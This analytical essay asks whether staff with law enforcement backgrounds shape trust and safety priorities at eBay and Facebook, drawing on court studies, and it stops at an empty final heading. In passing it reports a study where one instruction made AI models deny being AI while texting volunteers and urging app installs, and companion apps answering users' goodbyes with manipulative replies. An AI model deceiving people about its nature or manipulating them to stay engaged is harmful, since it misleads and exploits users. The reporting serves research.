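# How law enforcement backgrounds shape trust and safety priorities at technology firms

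## The claim and how it could be tested

Online marketplaces, social networks and AI companies employ teams to deal with people who use their products to defraud, threaten or exploit others. Such teams have existed since the late 1990s, and some of their members come from policing, criminal prosecution or intelligence work. Hiring them makes sense on its face, since someone who has spent ten years on fraud cases knows how a fraud ring operates. But people who have spent a career pursuing offenders may keep looking for offenders, and a company that relies on them may give less thought to harm with no offender behind it, such as harm from how a product works, how the company earns its money, or an AI system that acts in ways nobody intended.

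No study has yet measured whether law enforcement backgrounds shape trust and safety priorities inside a technology company. The claim is hard to test, partly because "the safety team" at a large company is usually several teams with different jobs.

### What the teams do

Trust and safety is the usual name for the teams that write and enforce a service's rules against abuse. In their draft textbook *Fighting the Forever War*, Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn distinguish this work from information security. A hacker who tricks a database into releasing private records creates a security problem, because the system does something its engineers never intended. Trust and safety deals with harm from what the textbook calls the "technically correct use" of a product, such as when someone sends a harmful message and the service stores and delivers it as designed.

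The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists a dozen functions, most of which involve no detective work. Policy writers draft the rules, operations staff review flagged posts, data scientists measure how much abuse gets through, and engineers build the software that finds it. Two functions are close to policing. Law enforcement response teams check and answer legal requests from the authorities. Threat discovery teams, which many companies call threat intelligence, investigate networks of hostile actors, such as fraud rings and state propaganda units, and work to remove them. Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* lists law, social science, engineering and law enforcement among the staff's backgrounds.

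Corporate security is a separate department from trust and safety. It protects the company's own employees, offices, secrets and systems, so a former detective who works there may spend the year on leaks and break-ins without ever seeing a user's complaint. AI alignment teams are even further removed from trust and safety work. They consist largely of machine-learning researchers who try to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, and who test for signs, such as deception, that it does not. An observer can't infer what these researchers study from a detective's presence in corporate security, yet a count of former officers across the whole payroll combines all these jobs.

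The label "former official" needs the same care because it covers people who worked in policing, criminal prosecution, intelligence or national security before they joined a company. A prosecutor builds a case against a named person for a court to decide, while an intelligence analyst may follow an adversary for years with no prospect of a trial. If people keep habits from their old jobs, former prosecutors and former analysts probably keep different ones.

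### Misuse, autonomy and structural risk

The suspicion also depends on how harms are sorted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most discussion of AI sorted its dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that a person will deliberately use a product or an AI model to cause harm, and criminal misuse is misuse that breaks the law. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Autonomy risk is a narrower category of accident, in which an AI system causes harm by pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. It excludes simple errors, such as a program mislabeling a photograph.

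Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these two categories leave out a great deal, and they added structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives, competition or the design of a system, with no single wrongdoer or malfunction to blame. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Neither better sensors nor replacing one engineer would have removed that pressure.

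On this account, explanations that cite misuse or accidents tend to stop at the last step in the causal chain, the person who did the harm or the machine that failed, so the remedies address only that person or machine.

### One scam, described three ways

A single case can fall under all three headings. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger texts the victim, builds affection or friendship over weeks, and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates run these scams, mostly with trafficked labour. From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily, typically to polish tone, translate and draft replies. The researchers found interviewees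 through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the figure does not give the rate across all compounds, but it leaves little doubt that the practice is common.

A threat intelligence investigator sees this as a problem of offenders. The syndicates have accounts, payment trails and managers, and the investigator's job is to find the accounts, close them and perhaps pass the names to the police. There is a good argument for working this way. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which caught none of them because each message looks like ordinary friendliness. The evidence of a crime is in who is sending the messages and to how many people, which is the sort of thing an investigator looks for.

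Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which 22 volunteers each texted with two partners, one human and one an AI model posing as human. An alignment researcher would notice that a single line of instruction was enough to make the models deny being AI, even though developers had trained them to disclose it. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent complied with the AI against 18 per cent with the human. These figures are suggestive at best, because they represent ten people against four, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised swindlers. The denial is the firmer finding, but it fits autonomy risk only loosely, since the model was obeying the person who had set it up. A model that lied about its nature unprompted would fit better.

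The structural description starts from the volunteers' reactions. They sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner, and one called it "almost addictive". Some companies sell that experience. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps such as Replika and Chai. According to the abstract of De Freitas's 2026 talk of the same title, over a third of the apps' replies to a farewell were manipulative, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14-fold. The companies are not criminals, and their apps have not malfunctioned. The scammers mostly used a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app, so it is an inference that a product tuned to hold people's affection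 is also a better tool for a con.

All three descriptions are accurate, but each implies a need for different staff and spending, and a company with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it among those needs.

### The claim as a chain

Stated with some care, the claim about former officials has four steps.

1. Companies hire former officials into safety work.
2. These people see problems as offenders to catch and cases to close.
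3. They have authority over what the company works on.
4. Attention to autonomy risk and structural risk falls as a result.

Hiring is the easy part of the claim to document. Job advertisements, public career profiles and company announcements are enough, provided that the observer records which team each person joined and how many colleagues came from other backgrounds. Twenty former officers would make up half of a department of forty but only 1% of a department of two thousand.

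Evidence about outlook is much harder to get, because the job itself shapes how people think, whatever their background. The CrimRxiv Consortium's *What is Trust & Safety, actually?*, a guide for criminologists considering the field, has a table matching criminology concepts to platform terms. Recidivism becomes ban evasion, organised crime becomes "coordinated inauthentic behavior", and criminal intelligence becomes threat intelligence. A philosophy graduate in a threat intelligence team would talk about bad actors too. Stamos, who describes his background as information security, does so without having had a police career. In his preface he says the industry's overriding failure is its slowness to foresee and react to the "misuse of new technologies by bad actors". So showing that former officers talk about offenders is not enough to show that police work shaped their outlook. A fair test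 would give the same case to colleagues in the same team, some with a police background and some without, and compare what they propose to do about it.

Situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology, tries to reduce crime by changing the setting so that offending becomes harder. The CrimRxiv table matches it with "safety by design". A former officer trained in that tradition could well ask for a change to the product before asking for an arrest, which might surprise a critic.

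Authority belongs to whoever sets budgets, chooses the measures of success and can delay a launch, and job titles are a poor guide to who that is. Stamos, who was Facebook's chief security officer in 2017, recalls that the heads of product decided which features to ship and how to judge them, while security and most safety staff reported to an executive who ran the parts of the business that the chief executive did not think critical. He has a stake in this account, because he gives it while describing a public scolding that he thinks he did not deserve. If he is even roughly right, a safety department made up entirely of detectives would have had little say over Facebook's priorities.

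Advocates of the claim are most likely to assume its last step, that crime-fighting displaced work on other risks. Growth in crime-fighting does not show that anything else shrank, because a company can hire ten investigators and keep all its design researchers. Showing displacement would require budgets, headcounts or research output on the other risks from before and after the hires, along with some reason to think the figures would otherwise have been higher. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that people worried about misuse sought lessons from fields such as biotechnology, while people worried about accidents turned to machine-learning engineers. They wanted social scientists and historians added because structural causes are hard to understand without them. Their work is of limited help in testing displacement, because it identifies missing expertise but does not show that the experts already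 involved were keeping others out.

### Selection, imprinting and control of the problem

Suppose a researcher surveyed fifty companies and found that those with more former officials spent a larger share of their safety budget on crime. Two explanations would fit equally well. One is selection, in which the companies already wanted to fight crime and hired people who could do it. The other is imprinting, in which the former officials carried habits of judgement from their earlier occupation into the new one and so changed what the companies did. For example, if a marketplace that is losing money to fraud hires a former detective in March and doubles its fraud team in June, the detective may have persuaded the board to expand the team, or the board may have already decided on both moves in February.

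The correlation is consistent with each of these explanations, and would be even in a larger survey. A record of the company's plans from before the hire would help distinguish them, as would a case in which an engineer replaced a former prosecutor while the company's problems stayed the same. It would also help to know whether people with longer police careers differ more from their colleagues, as one would expect if the habits come from the work.

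A further possibility concerns groups more than individuals. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in a 1988 book that occupations compete for control over problems, largely by defining them in terms of their own expertise. A later review, also titled *The system of professions*, gives psychotherapists and clergy as a case where one occupation took over problems from another, and lawyers and accountants as a case where the two reached a settlement. Abbott reserved the word "profession" for occupations that can do this by "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". The CrimRxiv table is a small example of this method, showing row by row that criminologists already have the concepts behind the vocabulary of platform work.

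In the romance scam, the company could define the problem as organised fraud, dishonest model behaviour or engineered attachment, and the group whose definition it adopts has a good claim to the budget. The reviewer also points out that Abbott's theory has a serious limit, because it can indicate where occupations will clash but not which of them will prevail. The theory is therefore a reason to watch how companies define their problems, but not a reason to expect that former police officers will define them.

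### Evidence from judges

Courts come closer than companies to a proper test, because judges come from different careers and do not choose their cases. *How Judges’ Professional Experience Impacts Case Outcomes* (Harris and Sen, 2024) examines 740,786 criminal charges that came before 1,381 American federal judges between 2010 and 2019. Within a given court and month, cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Harris and Sen therefore compared cases from the same court and period, and adjusted for the judge's sex, race and appointing president, among other factors.

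About 80 per cent of all charges ended in incarceration. The probability was up to 2.5 percentage points lower when the judge was a former public defender, a lawyer whom the state pays to represent defendants too poor to hire their own. It was nearly 3 points higher when the judge was a former prosecutor. Former public defenders also gave sentences about 16 months shorter after trials, but only about one charge in twenty went to trial, and their sentences after guilty pleas were no shorter or longer. Former prosecutors did not give clearly different sentence lengths after trials.

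Random assignment accounts for differences between cases, but not for differences between judges that predate their careers. Lawyers who already disliked prison may have gone into public defence for that reason. This resembles the selection problem, except that the worker does the choosing instead of the employer. To address it, Harris and Sen looked at length of service. The effect grew with each year a judge had spent as a public defender, as one would expect if the work had shaped them. They concede that the most committed defenders may have stayed longest.

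Another study bears more directly on police and prosecutors, and it gives less support to imprinting. In *Judicial Professional Background and Pretrial Detention Outcomes*, Topaz and Oren examined nearly 70,000 first court appearances in New York City. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were 3.9 percentage points more likely to order detention, and when they set cash bail, the amounts were about 32 per cent higher. But judges with longer law enforcement service were not consistently harsher. In *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue*, an essay in Inquest, Topaz concludes that the data lean towards selection, meaning that people already inclined to severity enter law enforcement and later become judges. A rapid change of outlook in the first year or two of service would produce the same pattern. Only two of the 84 judges with a law enforcement background had been police officers, so the findings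 are essentially about prosecutors.

The New York gap was widest for violent felonies, where judges have full discretion, and it mostly disappeared for most lesser charges, where a 2020 reform had narrowed their choices. If companies resemble courts, a former officer's background should matter most in decisions the law leaves open, such as whether to report a user to the police without being asked, and least where a statute determines what the company must do.

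The resemblance is otherwise limited. Both studies compare how people from different careers treat the same case, not which problems an institution takes up. A federal judge cannot set aside the day's drug charges to study why the drug market is structured as it is. Safety staff work in teams, on matters their employer has chosen, under managers who may have no experience of police work. The findings on judges therefore give some support to the step about outlook, with an effect of two or three points on a base of eighty, and almost none to the steps about authority and displacement. A company that assigns incoming abuse reports to whichever reviewer is free could run the same comparison on its own staff.

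## eBay and the former prosecutor who built its trust and safety department

The auction site eBay was among the first companies to use the phrase "trust and safety", and in 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a department with that name. Any mark prosecutors left on the field ought to be visible there. But the phrase originally had little to do with crime. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (Cryst, Grossman and colleagues) traces it to a 1999 press release for eBay's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". The programme gave users easy access to customer support and to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. *eBay Launches Redesigned Site* (Ginty, 1999) reported that by June of that year the site was taking bidders through a checklist of SafeHarbor options, including insurance, as they placed each bid.

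Rob Chesnut joined eBay in 1999 as a lawyer. According to his University of Colorado biography, he had spent 14 years at the US Justice Department, where he ran a major crimes unit and prosecuted Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. In a Harvard Law School profile from about 2001, he said he had been searching eBay for old Polaroid cameras late one night and sent in his résumé on "a total whim". The company called the next day.

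Chesnut's managers had about three years to watch him work before they gave him the new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, so eBay does not seem to have sought out a prosecutor to build a fraud department. That looks more like selection than imprinting, although three years was also long enough for him to convince his managers that they needed such a team.

### Fraud on an auction site

eBay never held the goods it listed. A buyer won an auction, sent money to a stranger and waited, and some sellers posted nothing, or posted a fake. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, received nearly 11,000 complaints of online auction fraud in 2000, against about 100 in 1997. Online auctions were growing quickly in those years, so the figures do not show that any one sale had become riskier, but no marketplace could ignore them. Boyd (2002), in *In Community We Trust*, adds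 that some trademark owners believed at least half the eBay items bearing their names were counterfeit.

At the time of the Harvard profile, eBay already had investigators who worked with law enforcement agencies to track down fraudulent sellers. Chesnut, then deputy general counsel, coordinated investigations with state, federal and foreign agencies. The 2002 team also aimed to identify fraud before the buyer's money reached the seller. Doing this across the roughly six million items on the site calls for software to flag suspicious patterns and people to check what it finds.

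PayPal, the payments company that eBay bought in 2002, offers a rough comparison for judging how much of this came from Chesnut's training. Its best-known founders, the programmer Max Levchin and the investor Peter Thiel, had not worked in law enforcement. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a PayPal insider described how the company learned to tell when someone was about to steal funds, stop the payment, investigate and "on occasion" bring the culprit to the police. The insider attributed PayPal's healthy valuation when it went public to this ability. PayPal had arrived at much the same methods as eBay without a prosecutor at its head, because fraud was costing it money. However, some of PayPal's investigators may have been former officers, and a list of them would make the comparison clearer.

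Chesnut did not always respond to a problem with an investigation. When a user told him that people were selling lawn darts, a garden toy banned in the United States since 1988, he worked with the product safety regulator to add a link to its list of banned products. That remedy assumes that sellers do not know the rules. His argument against screening every listing was one that any company's lawyer might have made. He said that the numbers were "unfathomable" and that the Communications Decency Act of 1996 discouraged eBay from editing its site. This was a convenient reading of the act, which also leaves companies free to moderate, as the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* explains.

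Chesnut's background probably mattered most in dealings with the police and prosecutors. Few prosecutors will take up the theft of one $150 camera, but they may pursue a seller with four hundred victims if somebody has collected the complaints and payment records in a usable form. A former prosecutor knows what that file should contain and whom to call about it. This is an inference from the job, and few documents are available to confirm it. Knittel and Menking, in *Bridging Theory & Practice*, note a lack of research on the profession's history, and most of what outsiders know about Chesnut's department comes from interviews with him and short biographies.

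eBay publicly measured its success by the share of users who had no trouble. Meg Whitman, its chief executive, said in 1999 that 99.97 per cent had a positive experience. eBay had 42.4 million registered users in 2002, and the remaining 0.03 per cent would be about 12,700 people. Boyd, a regular user, said 98 per cent of his auctions were satisfactory, though an unsatisfactory auction is not necessarily fraudulent. Volunteers who hunted for scams on the site gave much higher estimates of fraud in particular categories. Chesnut called these estimates "ridiculous" but declined to give Fortune figures of his own. eBay now reports that in 2024 it blocked 99.2 per cent of prohibited-item violations before they appeared on the site, but this figure can only include violations it eventually found.

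None of these figures would measure harm caused by eBay's own fees. In shill bidding, a seller or an accomplice places bids to push the price up. Because eBay took a percentage of the final price, this raised its income along with the seller's. Boyd found that the company had no systematic way to spot shill bidding and depended on users to report it. An investigator would pursue the shill bidder rather than examine the commission, which is where a structural analysis would start. It is unknown whether anyone in Chesnut's department raised the commission as a problem, and eBay had a financial reason to disregard that concern, whether or not it came from a former prosecutor.

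### Scores and refunds

eBay's older defence against fraud required no investigators at all. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other positive, negative or neutral, and the site displayed the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones beside each username. A pair of sunglasses marked newcomers, and coloured stars marked people with high scores. Bidders felt safer with a high-scoring seller, so a seller who cheated one buyer put later sales at risk. Nobody had to learn the seller's real name or prove anything in court.

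A feedback score restrains only people who plan to keep using their accounts. A thief can make one large haul and abandon the account, since the bad rating arrives after the money has gone. Calkins (2001), in *My Reputation Always Had More Fun Than Me*, argued that the feedback system had failed to prevent auction fraud effectively. She used the heading "Regulating Just Enough to Avoid Being Regulated" to sum up eBay's legal incentives.

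Insurance repays a defrauded buyer whether or not anyone catches the seller. Because the company bears the cost, it also has a reason to keep bad sellers out. eBay's free cover paid up to $200, less a $25 deductible. In 2003, PayPal began to protect eBay purchases up to $500 if the seller met certain conditions, such as having a verified account and being based in the United States or Canada (PayPal, 2003). Boyd disliked such schemes. He thought they made up for a lack of trust without building any, and he feared they would weaken the community that had kept users honest. But competition left eBay little choice. Amazon had opened a rival auction site in March 1999 that offered a guarantee from the start, according to Internet News' *Amazon.com Launches Auction Site* (1999).

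After Chesnut, a former prosecutor, took over the department, the maximum buyer protection payout more than doubled within about a year. The purchase of PayPal may explain the increase, and Chesnut may have had no part in it, but buyer protection should have stagnated if crime-fighting had displaced other approaches.

Feedback and investigation also came to depend on each other. eBay now searches its feedback for signs of bad sellers, while its investigators refer cases of counterfeiting and retail theft to the police. Feedback keeps established sellers honest and investigators deal with people who never cared about their score, a division of labour that makes sense whoever runs the department.

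### Where the people went

Goldman's *The eBay In-House Legal Department's Remarkable Legacy of General Counsels* reproduces a list of more than 50 eBay lawyers who became general counsel at other companies. The list includes Chesnut, who held that job at the education company Chegg and at Airbnb, where he later became chief ethics officer. The list shows that eBay's legal department was well connected, but it is poor evidence that a prosecutor's outlook spread through the industry, because it covers lawyers of every kind.

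In 2024, Chesnut wrote that deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, gave him the same sinking feeling as the first phishing email he saw at eBay, according to EcommerceBytes' *Former Head of eBay Trust and Safety Worries about Deepfakes*. He was responding to a case in which criminals used a fake video of a finance worker's boss to trick the worker out of $25 million. A former prosecutor might well notice this kind of misuse first, but so might anyone who had run eBay's fraud team.

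Joe Sullivan prosecuted computer crime as a federal attorney in Northern California before joining eBay in 2002, where he worked on trust and safety. He moved to Facebook in 2008, became its chief security officer, and took the same title at Uber in 2015. Over these years his work shifted from fraud against users towards protecting the company itself. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 under an agreement that they would keep quiet, and Sullivan, despite his background as a prosecutor, did not report them to the authorities. In 2022 a federal jury convicted him of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony.

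Stamos, who had no police career, replaced him at Facebook in 2015. Comparing the two men comes close to separating the influence of a person's background from that of a company's needs. But the job changed almost at once because Russian operatives used Facebook to try to influence the 2016 American election, and it is hard to separate the effect of that event from any difference between the two men's priorities.

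### The harassment of David and Ina Steiner

In August 2019, when Chesnut was at Airbnb, members of eBay's security staff terrorised a couple in Natick, Massachusetts. David and Ina Steiner published EcommerceBytes, a newsletter for online sellers that was often critical of eBay. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Information*, a charging document whose allegations eBay later accepted as true, the staff sent the couple live spiders and cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a book about surviving the death of a spouse. They also sent threats from fake Twitter accounts, posted the couple's address and advertised sexual encounters at the house. Then three of them flew to Boston, tried to fit a tracking device to the couple's car, and followed David Steiner around town in a rented van.

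These people worked in corporate security, not trust and safety. AI companies now hire investigators in corporate security to guard against insiders. The eBay division looked after the physical security and reputation of the company's employees and facilities. Jim Baugh, its senior director, led the campaign. He had a background in intelligence, according to *DOJ Confirms Former eBay Security Chief's CIA Past* on the trade blog Value Added Resource. Two of the other six participants, Brian Gilbert and Philip Cooke, were retired police captains from Santa Clara, California.

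The plan used police and intelligence methods throughout. Baugh ordered a "person of interest" report, a standard security document, that would list the Steiners as the company's top threats, and told an analyst to invent the threats. The team listened to the local police radio to avoid detection. Under what they called the White Knight Strategy, Gilbert, a former police captain, was to approach the couple and offer to help stop the harassment that he and his colleagues were secretly carrying out. His background suited him to that role better than a software engineer's would have.

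The choice of target is harder to blame on policing. Baugh had first taken ideas about the Steiners to the head of global operations, who told him to "stand down and leave it alone". The communications chief overruled her, writing that Ina Steiner "needs to be crushed". On 1 August the chief executive, Devin Wenig, texted that if they were ever going to "take her down", now was the time. The communications chief passed the message to Baugh and wrote a few days later, "I want to see ashes." He also borrowed a theory of policing, complaining of a "blind eye toward graffiti that turns into mayhem". An outside consultant had suggested promoting friendlier articles or closing the couple's eBay accounts, but the company did neither.

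Simpson (2026) reports in *eBay Settles Massachusetts Couple's Harassment, Stalking Claims for $55.7 Million* that Wenig maintains staff carried out the harassment in secret and without his knowledge. Prosecutors charged none of the three executives. All seven participants pleaded guilty. Baugh received 57 months in prison and Cooke received 18. Two others went to prison, one for a year and the other for two, and two more served a year of home confinement. Gilbert, the last to be sentenced, received time served and a $20,000 fine in July 2024.

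In January 2024 eBay accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors will drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions. It paid $3 million, the maximum fine for the six offences, and took on an outside compliance monitor for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* faults the company for praising Wenig when he left and paying him more than $40 million in severance. The Steiners' civil suit ended in July 2026. Willingham (2026) reports in *eBays agreed to pay nearly $50 million to couple sent cockroaches* that they received $48.7 million, including $2 million from Wenig, and that he and eBay promised another $7 million to charity.

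This case supports the claim that former officers' skills work just as well against a journalist as against a thief once senior people want the journalist silenced. A critic of police hiring could cite it as proof of what former officers do inside a company, but the evidence is too limited for that. The charging document identifies a police career for only two of the seven, and there is no similar team without former officers to compare with this one. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced*, Jodi Cohen, who led the FBI's Boston office, said that Gilbert, as a former officer, should have stepped in and stopped the campaign. She was assuming that police work leaves people with a respect for the law that outlasts the job, which is also a claim about imprinting, but it did not hold for Gilbert.

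## Facebook, where one team pursued hostile actors and another studied the ranking system

eBay offers no second programme to set beside its investigators, but Facebook does. After the 2016 American election the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, expanded the teams that hunted terrorists, fraudsters and state propagandists. It also had a team called Civic Integrity, which looked at how Facebook itself affected elections and public debate, including through the system that decides which posts each user sees first. Both worked under the same chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the same years. The hunt for hostile actors has kept expanding, but Facebook broke up Civic Integrity in December 2020.

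Of the two programmes, the one known for recruiting prosecutors and intelligence officers survived, as the claim about former officials would predict. But it also cost less, had results that were easier to count and carried less political risk, and those differences probably explain its survival better.

### The people who pursued hostile actors

Monika Bickert told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2018) that she had spent a decade as a federal prosecutor. At Facebook she was lead security counsel and then head of product policy and counterterrorism. The product policy team wrote the rules on what users could post, so a former prosecutor had authority over speech on the site, though not over how engineers built it.

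Several of her colleagues came from national security. MacLeod lists them in a hostile article for MintPress News based largely on public career profiles. Nathaniel Gleicher, head of security policy, and David Agranovich, director of global threat disruption, had both worked for the National Security Council, which advises the American president. Emily Vacher, a trust and safety director, had been an FBI agent and helped design the alerts that tell users about missing children nearby. Aaron Berman left the CIA in 2019 to manage policy on misinformation, a job concerned more with what people say than with catching offenders. MacLeod finds dozens of former CIA staff at the company but does not calculate what share of these teams they made up.

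Not all of them joined after the Russian interference of 2016. Vacher left the FBI in 2011. Brian Fishman, a terrorism researcher formerly at the US military academy at West Point, joined in 2016 to run policy on what Facebook called dangerous organisations. In the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022), he recalled that the original mission was to deal with ISIS, which was then "all over the internet". CJR's *New details on the friction Trump caused inside Facebook* dates the discovery of the Russian activity to March 2016, nine months before Zuckerberg heard of it. The security staff who discovered it worked under Stamos, who had no police career. Facebook had both problems before it expanded the teams that dealt with them, which fits selection better than imprinting.

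By June 2017, more than 150 people at Facebook worked mainly on terrorism. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2017) described them as academics, engineers, analysts, former prosecutors and former law enforcement agents. Their software compared new uploads with known propaganda and followed connections from banned accounts to find others with many banned friends, much as a detective maps a gang. People judged which threats were credible enough to report to the police, because computers did this poorly. The company also tried to prevent extremism without targeting suspects, by supporting community groups that argued against it online.

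### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Fishman told the committee that a platform's rules can target actors, behaviour or content. His rules targeted actors, so a member of ISIS could not use Facebook even to talk about the weather. Hate speech rules target content, and moderators can apply them only after someone has posted. The rule Gleicher became known for targets behaviour.

Facebook bans what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) defines this as accounts and pages that act in concert to deceive others about their identity or purpose. The rule requires both coordination and deception, so a thousand real supporters who post their party's slogan on the same morning do not break it. A public relations agency breaks it by running those thousand accounts under invented names, even if every post is true. Spam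 and bought "likes" come under a less severe rule, with penalties from a warning to removal.

Investigators look for patterns of behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, and they work outward from whatever they find first. Gleicher (2018) describes a small case in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook*. In mid-July 2018, his colleagues identified the first of eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. They kept investigating for about two weeks and then removed all 32 on one morning. Removing them one by one would have warned the operators. Meta calls its method "network disruption" and says it makes it harder for a group to return. The company then uses software to look for the same people coming back.

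Gleicher ignored content because he thought most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable from an honest source. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a case that supports his view. A Russian state-linked organisation wanted Americans to think well of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. Among other things, its fake accounts promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him, and it ran surveys to see whether Americans viewed him positively. A moderator who read only the posts would have found little to remove. Ignoring content also spares the company from ruling on who is right in a political argument, which is presumably part of the appeal.

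Facebook's punishment of a campaign depended on who was behind it, though its detection did not. Gleicher wrote that enforcement in general did not depend on this. In a domestic campaign with no government behind it, Facebook removed the accounts directly involved. If a foreign actor or a government was responsible, it removed everything that the people and organisations behind the operation had on the site, and announced the removal at once. A former National Security Council official might draw that line, but after 2016 so might anyone else.

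The announcements gave the number of accounts and followers, the country of origin, the targets and any advertising spending, usually with sample posts. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) counted over 150 operations since 2017. By August 2026, Meta had traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. MacLeod took the absence of American government operations from such lists as a sign of the staff's loyalties. Late in 2022, after his article, Meta reported one and linked it to people associated with the American military. Fishman also said that Facebook had banned far more white supremacist groups than all Western governments combined, so its staff were not simply copying Washington's list of enemies.

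The rule against fake identities proved weak after the 2020 election, when Facebook groups under the name Stop the Steal spread the false claim that Donald Trump had won. Many of the people in these groups used their own names, so the rule did not apply to them. Facebook closed the first group on 5 November, but dozens of look-alikes replaced it. According to an internal review reported by Fortune (2021), it became clear only later that the slogan had become a rallying point for a violent movement. The review acknowledged that the company had little policy on "coordinated authentic harm".

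Fishman's account of those weeks is the best evidence in the Facebook case of how an investigator's outlook works in practice. His team followed known violent groups across the whole internet, an approach he called an "intelligence model" and thought unusual in the industry. This helped him see, around New Year, that talk on other sites was becoming more specific about the Capitol. Facebook's election operations centre had been planning around the Georgia election on 5 January, and he got it to stay on high alert for the 6th. But on the day he was thinking more about organised groups such as the Proud Boys than about the much larger crowd that had absorbed misinformation. He told the committee that the two overlapped and that the overlap was difficult. Fishman was a researcher by training, so this outlook does not require a police career, and the job itself may be enough to produce it.

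### Civic Integrity and the ranking system

Civic Integrity was more concerned with misinformed users than with hostile actors. Heath, who reported on the team's break-up for The Information, put its size at roughly 300 people. Fishman described it as a product team with its own engineers, a considerable advantage at Facebook because "everybody at a tech company orbits around the engineers". Its members took an informal oath to serve "the people's interest first, not Facebook's", according to Time's *How Facebook forced a reckoning by shutting down the team* (2021).

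Facebook has far more posts available for each user than anyone could read. Its software predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post, turns the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In 2018 the company changed the scoring to favour "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to comments and reshares. According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 articles on leaked documents, a like was worth one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment 30. But a furious argument draws comments at least as readily as news of a birth, so a publisher or political party that notices this has a reason to post things that start arguments.

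The documents came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Civic Integrity, and showed, in Time's summary, that the change had rewarded divisive posts and misinformation. This is a fairly pure example of structural risk, since the software worked as designed and no hostile actor was needed. Zuckerberg protested that Facebook does not "set out to build products that make people angry or depressed". LSE replied on its blog that he was accused of building products to maximise engagement, which brought anger with it, and that nobody had accused him of setting out to cause it. The internal findings concern what the system rewarded and do not show how far it changed anyone's politics.

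Teams other than Civic Integrity also studied these effects. Haugen collected research from across the company, much of it unrelated to her own job, so the division between one team for offenders and another for design was less clear than it would look on an organisation chart.

Facebook did act on some of the research. The Journal reported that in 2020 data scientists proposed removing the extra score for posts that the software predicted would be reshared in long chains. Facebook made the change for posts about politics and health, where tests had shown that it reduced false content. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg did not want to if it reduced engagement. The company also introduced dozens of temporary measures against hateful and deceptive content for the 2020 election. Nieman Lab recounts that it rolled many of them back after the vote.

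Other proposals failed. *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*, a BuzzFeed News report, quotes a note from a researcher who quit in August 2020. The researcher wrote that managers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" well-supported proposals, often for fear of how the public and policymakers would react. Yael Eisenstat, who worked on election integrity for political advertising in 2018, proposed a plan to stop advertisements that might discourage people from voting, and engineers across the company supported it. In The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy* she blames its failure on politics, because enforcement would probably have fallen more heavily on the right. This is her own account, but the researcher's note, written independently, gives much the same reason.

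In December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook moved Civic Integrity's staff into a larger organisation called Central Integrity under Guy Rosen, a vice president. Rosen denied that the team had been disbanded and said the aim was to apply its methods to other subjects, such as health. Former employees told reporters that management had tired of the team's criticism, and one told Time that the teams that remained had "significantly less power to implement change". In Tech Policy Press's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Haugen recalls contacting a Journal reporter on the day of the break-up.

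Later events favour the former employees' version. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reports that the core election team shrank from more than 300 people in 2020 to about 60 two years later, though other employees spent part of their time on elections. In August 2022, Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Civic Integrity, complained that Meta's plans for that year's midterms did not mention temporary ranking changes. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* quotes him calling this a "big step backwards". It is hard to see why so little of the team's work continued into the next election if the reorganisation was meant to spread that work more widely.

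### Why one programme lasted

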